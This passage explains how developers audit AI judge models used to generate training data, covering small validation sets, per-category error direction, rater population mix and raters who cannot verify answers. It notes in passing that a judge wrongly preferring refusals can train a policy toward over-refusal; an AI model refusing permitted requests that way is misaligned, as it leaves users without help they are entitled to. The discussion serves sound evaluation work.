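In *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, Google's Chrome for Developers documentation recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with human ratings on 30 to 50 examples. Developers revise the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently match the ratings, and then, according to *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, test it on new inputs. This test is essential because instructions revised to fit 40 examples may not work on others.

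A set of this size can reveal a badly designed judge, but it is too small to show that a judge is reliable enough to produce training data. If a judge gets 90 percent of 40 examples right, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. A kind of request that makes up 2 percent of the data would appear about once in those 40 examples.

Both pieces of guidance concern judges that evaluate finished outputs. An audit of a judge used in training should also report the errors and their direction separately for each important kind of request. Two judges can have the same accuracy but lead to opposite policies if one wrongly prefers refusals and the other wrongly prefers compliance. The developer also needs to repeat the audit on the policy's latest answers, because training changes the answers the judge evaluates. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which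 describes a software tool from the research institute RAND, lists sensitivity to prompt wording and poor calibration among the known problems with AI judges. Both can change whenever the developer edits the judge's instructions.

### Divided raters and answers they can't check

All these methods treat human labels as the standard, but on some questions people want different things. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another prefer a direct answer to a sensitive request. The direct answer gets 45 percent of the labels if raters are split evenly between the groups, and 54 percent if four out of five come from the first group. With the second mix, the same judge would need a different correction, and the policy would learn the opposite preference. Collecting more labels makes either figure more precise, but the developer still has to decide which mix of raters is right.

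Du and colleagues warn that preference data may not represent everyone, and advise developers to test their models against the population they intend to serve. For a product with users in many countries, someone has to decide who belongs to that population and how much each group counts. Mahan and colleagues note that a conventional preference model gives each answer a single score, which can't represent conflicting views. They suggest that a judge that models the reasons behind people's preferences might do better, but they didn't test this.

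Human labels can also be wrong because the rater can't check the answer. An ordinary rater may not know whether a stated dose of zolpidem is dangerous, or whether a long program has a subtle bug. If the judge is right about such a case and the rater is wrong, the correction treats the judge's verdict as bias and moves the policy toward the rater's mistake. This could happen often with a strong judge, since Li and colleagues found that most of GPT-6's apparent errors on the factuality benchmark they re-examined were mistakes in the labels.

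For answers like these, raters need the relevant source, a program that can test the code, or enough expertise and time to work through the problem. Otherwise their labels record only which answer looked better to them.
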